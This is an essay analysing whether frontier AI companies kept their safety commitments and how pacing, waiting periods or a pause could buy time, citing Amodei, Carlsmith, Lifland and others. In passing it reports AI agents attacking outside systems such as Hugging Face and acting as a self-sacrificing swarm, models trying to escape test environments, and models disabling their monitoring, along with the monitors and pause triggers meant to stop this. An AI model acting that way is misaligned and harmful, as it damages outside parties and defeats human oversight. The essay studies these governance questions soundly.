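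The last three are public statements and lobbying. Anthropic told Congress that Claude's attacks on outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that explanation. After the White House accord on superintelligence, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also shared its draft federal bill with Congress.

Amodei answered at length. He called the first four items ordinary business that predated his appeal for a slower pace, and defended the two changes to commitments as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. He then offered a list of his own, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's:

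- helping to pass California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, and arguing for a stronger version;
- strict filters against biological misuse;
- delaying the general release of the Mythos-class models;
- an essay on AI policy;
- refusing the US military's terms;
- supporting limits on chip exports;
- refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies;
- publishing extensive reports on its models;
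- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices put Anthropic at a disadvantage, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. The choices aren't equally good evidence. Limits on chip exports, for example, hold back Chinese competitors, so Anthropic might favour them even if it cared only about winning. The filters and the Mythos delay are much stronger evidence, because Anthropic lost customers and time through them while its competitors stayed free to sell.

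The two lists mostly cover different things. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will give up money, and even part of a lead. Calvin's shows that it still invests in speed and has kept the freedom to continue when its own standards aren't met. Both can be true of a company that will give up a great deal for safety as long as it doesn't fall behind. Zarkesh describes Anthropic this way, recalling how much it seemed to take before the company would risk losing its place.

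### Pressure, learning or insincerity

The record could mean that the companies gave way to competition, that they learned their promises were badly designed, or that they never meant them.

The crudest version of the last explanation, that the founders invented the danger to sell AI, is very hard to believe. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page record of Amodei debating strategy on the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei publicly worried about an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. That year Page Hedley, an adviser he had hired, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

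A narrower version is more plausible. People can sincerely fear AI and still make promises they don't expect to keep. Heidy Khlaaf calls Anthropic's policy a "veneer of safety" in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The LessWrong version of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky as writing that he had never given the policy the slightest credence. Anthropic benefited when recruits and critics believed the policy was binding, and did too little to correct them. That was misleading even if each employee who called the policy binding was being honest.

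Honest learning explains some of Anthropic's changes well, such as the longer gap between tests. It explains the dropped commitment to pause less well, because much of what Anthropic learned was that rivals and governments wouldn't follow its example, and METR had already planned for that possibility in 2023. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. Learning hardly explains the Superalignment team's shortfall in computing power, since the problem the team was working on remained unsolved.

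Competitive pressure is the explanation that fits the most cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cited rivals when they loosened a commitment, and the promises companies dropped were mostly ones that could have made them lose their competitive position or their investors. But companies also have a motive to blame competition, because doing so makes their decisions seem forced.

Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI never set aside the 20% in its internal plans, it probably didn't mean the promise. If it set the processors aside and then gave them to product teams, pressure is more likely. Drafts of Anthropic's new policy from 2025 would show whether the people who wrote it first complained about bad measurements or about falling behind. A company that gave way only to competition should welcome a law that imposed its old standard on everyone, while one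 that never meant its promise would try to weaken such a law. If a company was learning, it should sometimes adopt a rule that slows it down when no rival has adopted one.

Anthropic could supply one piece of evidence itself. Karnofsky believes it might be right for the company to pause unilaterally in some future circumstances, and has described them in a private document that he may adapt for publication. If he published it, outsiders could at least tell when those circumstances had arrived and ask why the company had not paused.

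## Slowing down: when a lead is turned into time for safety

Founders who wanted to reach advanced AI first often planned to slow down once they were ahead and use the time to make their systems safe. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down even though rivals will overtake it. Dropping out can make sense for a developer that thinks the next step is too dangerous, and it frees staff and computing power for safety research that everyone can use. But founders who justify building AI by the hope of being first need a lead long enough to do useful safety work before rivals catch up.

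### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a developer is six months ahead, meaning its nearest rival needs six months at the usual pace to match it. If the developer stops, the rival catches up in six months. If the developer continues at half speed, the rival takes a year to catch up, but the developer makes six months' worth of progress in that year. Either way, the developer has delayed its own progress by six months in total when the rival catches up.

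How long the leader can delay also depends on the rival's speed. If the lead is L months and the rival moves at v times the usual pace, the leader can delay for at most L / v months. A rival that reads the leader's research, or trains its models on the outputs of the leader's models, moves faster than it could alone. At one and a half times the usual pace, it closes a six-month gap in four months. Anyone who steals the leader's model weights closes the gap immediately. If a shortage of chips slows the rival to two-thirds of the usual pace, the six-month gap lasts nine months.

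*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company that slows down alone therefore has only a few months before a domestic rival catches up. If one rule bound all the American companies, they could use the country's lead over China instead. For a company three months ahead of its American rivals and nine months ahead of China, the rule would triple the time available.

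### The compute overhang

OpenAI gave the main argument against waiting in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Chips improve and companies keep buying them, so if developers stop training stronger models for a while, unused computing power accumulates. This accumulation, called a compute overhang, could allow a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. OpenAI therefore preferred AGI to arrive early and improve slowly afterwards, which would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

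In Gan's model of three racing companies, growth in computing power shortens the delay gained by slowing down. At full speed, the companies put half their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months. Halving that share delays the finish only to 22.1 months, partly because of diminishing returns. Half the computing power slows research by only about 29%, which would stretch 18 months to about 25 if the companies' total computing power stayed fixed. But in the model that total doubles every six months whatever they do, so a slower company does its later work with more computing power. This growth removes about three of the seven months the cut would otherwise have added.

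Under the same rules, if the companies stopped all capability research for the first year, they would resume with four times the computing power and finish only about five months later than if they had never stopped. A year's halt that began in month 15, about halfway up the model's capability scale, would delay the finish by more than ten months. But the companies would then cover the second half of the scale, where most of the danger lies, in about a month and a half instead of three.

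A halt gains time, but development may be more abrupt afterward. Whether the halt is worthwhile depends partly on what safety researchers learn during it and partly on how it ends. Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would keep restraints in force at every new level of capability, so that a developer with a large stock of unused chips would still have to justify each advance.

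The overhang argument also assumes that chips accumulate at the same rate whatever developers do, but companies buy chips because better models attract customers and investors. In January 2025 OpenAI itself announced Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion into data centres over four years. Building better models now may leave fewer chips idle today but attract the money for far more chips later. For example, if computing power doubles every year while developers keep releasing better models, but grows by 40% a year when they hold back, then after three years there would be almost three times as much computing power if they kept releasing. A pause that began then would create a larger overhang.

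This was a good reply in 2023. It is weaker now because a pause can't undo the data centres that companies have already built, though it might still discourage new orders.

OpenAI also argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger models lets people and governments adapt, notice faults and write rules. ChatGPT did alert the public to what AI could do. However, this argument supports small steps and has little bearing on how quickly they should follow one another, since a developer could leave more time between small releases. Gradual release also helps society adapt only to the models it can see, so it helps less if companies use much stronger ones internally. In the same statement, OpenAI accepted that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models.

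### The 2026 turn towards pacing

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on technological risks, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers agreed. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company wanted this option in case AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage the consequences, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, not private companies acting alone.

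Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In his September essay, Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess by the head of a competing company. But he acknowledged that Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

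The companies first improved their monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, beginning in April, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures can stop a misbehaving model but don't by themselves slow the development of the next one.

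For that, Amodei proposed three steps in September:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
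3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with due attention to whether anyone can verify it, while the United States keeps its limits on chip exports.

He compared the first step, embedding evaluators in AI companies, to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators matter for pacing because only someone inside a company can check whether it has really slowed down. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun it. A company can't take the other two steps by itself, and antitrust law may hinder the second.

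### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord covers more than systems beyond human ability. It provides for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

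- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and oversees repairs.

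The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These measures could later become law, but the Accord itself is not legally binding. It has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, and Gan points out that companies don't have to publish the audit results.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". On the same day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, part of OpenAI's problem was that executives ignored the people who saw the danger. Another internal team might be ignored too, so the outside auditor is probably the most useful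 of the four layers, provided that someone is required to act on the findings.

### What the November proposals would achieve

Two months later, Amodei published five principles for legislation, most of which Lifland quotes in his response for the AI Futures Project. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement. The last principle, pacing, would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

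Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to. This is better than the position in Anthropic's October draft bill.

The waiting period is the most specific of his proposals. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

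Lifland gives his group's projections of how much these measures would slow development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate the resulting delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Under way at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
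| 14-day waiting period | Experiment at Anthropic | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day waiting period, or 60 to 90 days in Lifland's case | Proposed law | About 2 months for full automation of AI research (Lifland); 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

The waiting periods achieve fairly little because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay to superintelligence can exceed 60 days because the company must wait again after each new model. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's projections for waiting periods also assume that companies apply them throughout the takeoff.

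Even the 60-day rule would provide only about a third of a year, far less than the extra year or two Amodei wants. He may expect his fifth principle to provide most of that time, but its effect would depend on where the government set the thresholds and what it accepted as adequate safety.

He also called the six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the companies are. It may be substantial commercially if Anthropic's next model reaches customers six weeks later. But if Lifland is right that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic has given up very little of its lead in the capabilities that matter most. Lifland thinks his estimate is slightly too low because his group's model understates the delay's effect.

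A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replies that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. The embedded evaluators could determine whether the delay is real if they had records of how the computers were used before and after the decision, and permission to publish what they found.

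Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Inspectors can count processors more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic, for example, had trouble deciding whether its own models had crossed its biological-weapons thresholds. But a fixed cap would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs eight times the permitted computing power today would fit under the limit in two years, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap.

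### The dispute over a pause

Amodei rejects a pause because he wants to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safety was achievable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei largely asserts that AI can be built safely instead of arguing for it. Amodei's strategy depends on this claim being true. Slowing down by a year or two may be enough if competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small, but it may not be if alignment needs a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule.

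The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that this would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, which would help the two countries negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Meanwhile, the United States would try to slow China down.

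Like Amodei's plan, this one wouldn't let China win, even though it includes a pause. But Amodei treats the danger from authoritarian rivals as a reason not to stop, while Lifland's group would stop first and then find out whether China would agree to do the same. They also disagree about how long alignment will take. Lifland expects it to take far longer than the American lead would last, so his plan needs an international agreement, which Amodei's apparently doesn't.

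Carlsmith, writing for himself and not for Anthropic, argues for "building the brakes", meaning putting the world in a position to stop if evidence shows that it must. People who disagree about whether to pause today can support this if they accept that a pause might someday be necessary. He also opposes campaigners who would abandon technical safety work to focus entirely on a ban, because a ban might fail or last only a few years, and researchers would then need what they had learned from that work.

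His essay also considers whether a pause would be worthwhile even if everyone obeyed it. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters, waiting for it leaves people exposed to both. Carlsmith puts an average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. As a rough rule, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk people run by waiting. He thinks delaying could easily meet this standard for at least a few years.

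Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and uses a higher annual risk of death, 2.5%. Carlsmith reports Bostrom's conclusion that even an ideal pause should generally last no more than a few years. Both calculations depend more on how fast the danger falls than on how large it is at the start. Suppose safety research would cut the risk by 5 percentage points in the first year of a pause, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and half a point in the fourth. By Bostrom's figure, people should wait about one year. By Carlsmith's figure for individual deaths, they should wait three years, or at least four if only humanity's survival counts.

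These calculations are useful against both extremes. A developer can't dismiss a delay just by listing AI's benefits, because a short delay may make people much more likely to live to enjoy them. But campaigners who would wait for near certainty, however slow the research, need to explain why the last small reduction in risk would be worth the extra years of waiting.

### If authoritarian rivals don't slow down

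The most serious objection to slowing down is that an authoritarian government could use the time to catch up and then gain lasting military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. The trade-off is most severe if democratic countries restrain their own companies while other countries keep developing AI at full speed.

One reply is that the democracies have time for some delay. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. By the earlier formula, a nine-month lead lasts more than 13 months if chip controls slow China to two-thirds of its usual pace. Amodei wants both controls and cooperation, but controls that slow a rival may also make it less willing to cooperate. He reports that the White House has taken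 steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start on cooperation.

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement and some way to check that it was complying. Inspectors would have an advantage in monitoring computing power, because the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies and large data centres are hard to hide, but research on better methods is much easier to conceal. At the rate of progress Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research.

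Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous development for at least a few years, but not for decades. He compares the problem to the treaty banning biological weapons, which lacked effective inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. A regime strict enough to find every hidden project might need surveillance that would itself be dangerous.

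Permission to resume development is also harder to arrange between countries than within one. A national regulator can examine a company's confidential methods and approve its next model without giving those methods to competitors, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and each government would suspect the others of passing its secrets to their own projects. The leading country might have to give up much of its technical advantage to get approval. A simple freeze avoids this problem, but it leaves countries with no agreed way to end the freeze.

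None of this shows that authoritarian governments will refuse. They would also lose if AI escaped human control, and a democratic government that assumes they will race gives them a reason to do so. To test their willingness without giving up its whole lead, a democratic government can offer a verified limit that takes effect only when both sides accept inspection.

### What a developer needs before it slows down

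A developer first needs a real lead, and it may not know whether it has one. Rivals keep their best models private, so public releases can make a leader look further ahead than it is. A shared measure would help, and pretraining loss, which OpenAI has published, could be one. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct next word a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and at 60% the loss falls to 0.51. If every company tested its models on the same text, regulators could compare them and limit how fast the loss fell. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect improvements from later training, such as reinforcement learning, so regulators would need other measures too.

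The models also have to be secure, or someone could steal them and end the developer's lead during a delay. Amodei said that better protecting model weights was one of the two main reasons for the six-week delay. Using a short delay to improve security can make a longer one possible.

The developer should decide in advance what will trigger a slowdown, because staff and investors will have strong reasons to object then. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought AI could be safe doesn't provide such a trigger, since outsiders can't observe when a company changes its mind. OpenAI's monitoring rule is a better example on a small scale, with an automatic pause if nobody resolves an alert within 30 minutes. For a whole training programme, the trigger could be outside evaluators finding that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, or that the company could no longer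 explain how its AI had designed the next model.

Evaluators must be able to confirm that the company has slowed down. They need access to its computing records and internal models, and the right to report to someone who can act if it hasn't. If the company could withdraw that access or keep the findings secret, rivals would have little reason to trust that it had slowed down.

If safety work needs more time than the lead provides, the developer needs limits that bind its rivals too. A company three months ahead can't pause for a year by itself without losing its lead. It can still prepare for a joint pause by supporting a law that would require everyone to stop under the same conditions, and by stating publicly how long it would wait if the others waited too.

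Finally, the developer needs a plan for using the time. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky and Soares would use a long pause to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. He expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, and would instead rely mainly on automated alignment research, which needs capable models and a lot of computing power. A pause that banned all work with advanced AI would stop that research too. The plan should also fit the length of the delay. In six months, a developer could secure its weights and test known remedies on its most capable model, but it would be unwise to count on finding a new theory of alignment.
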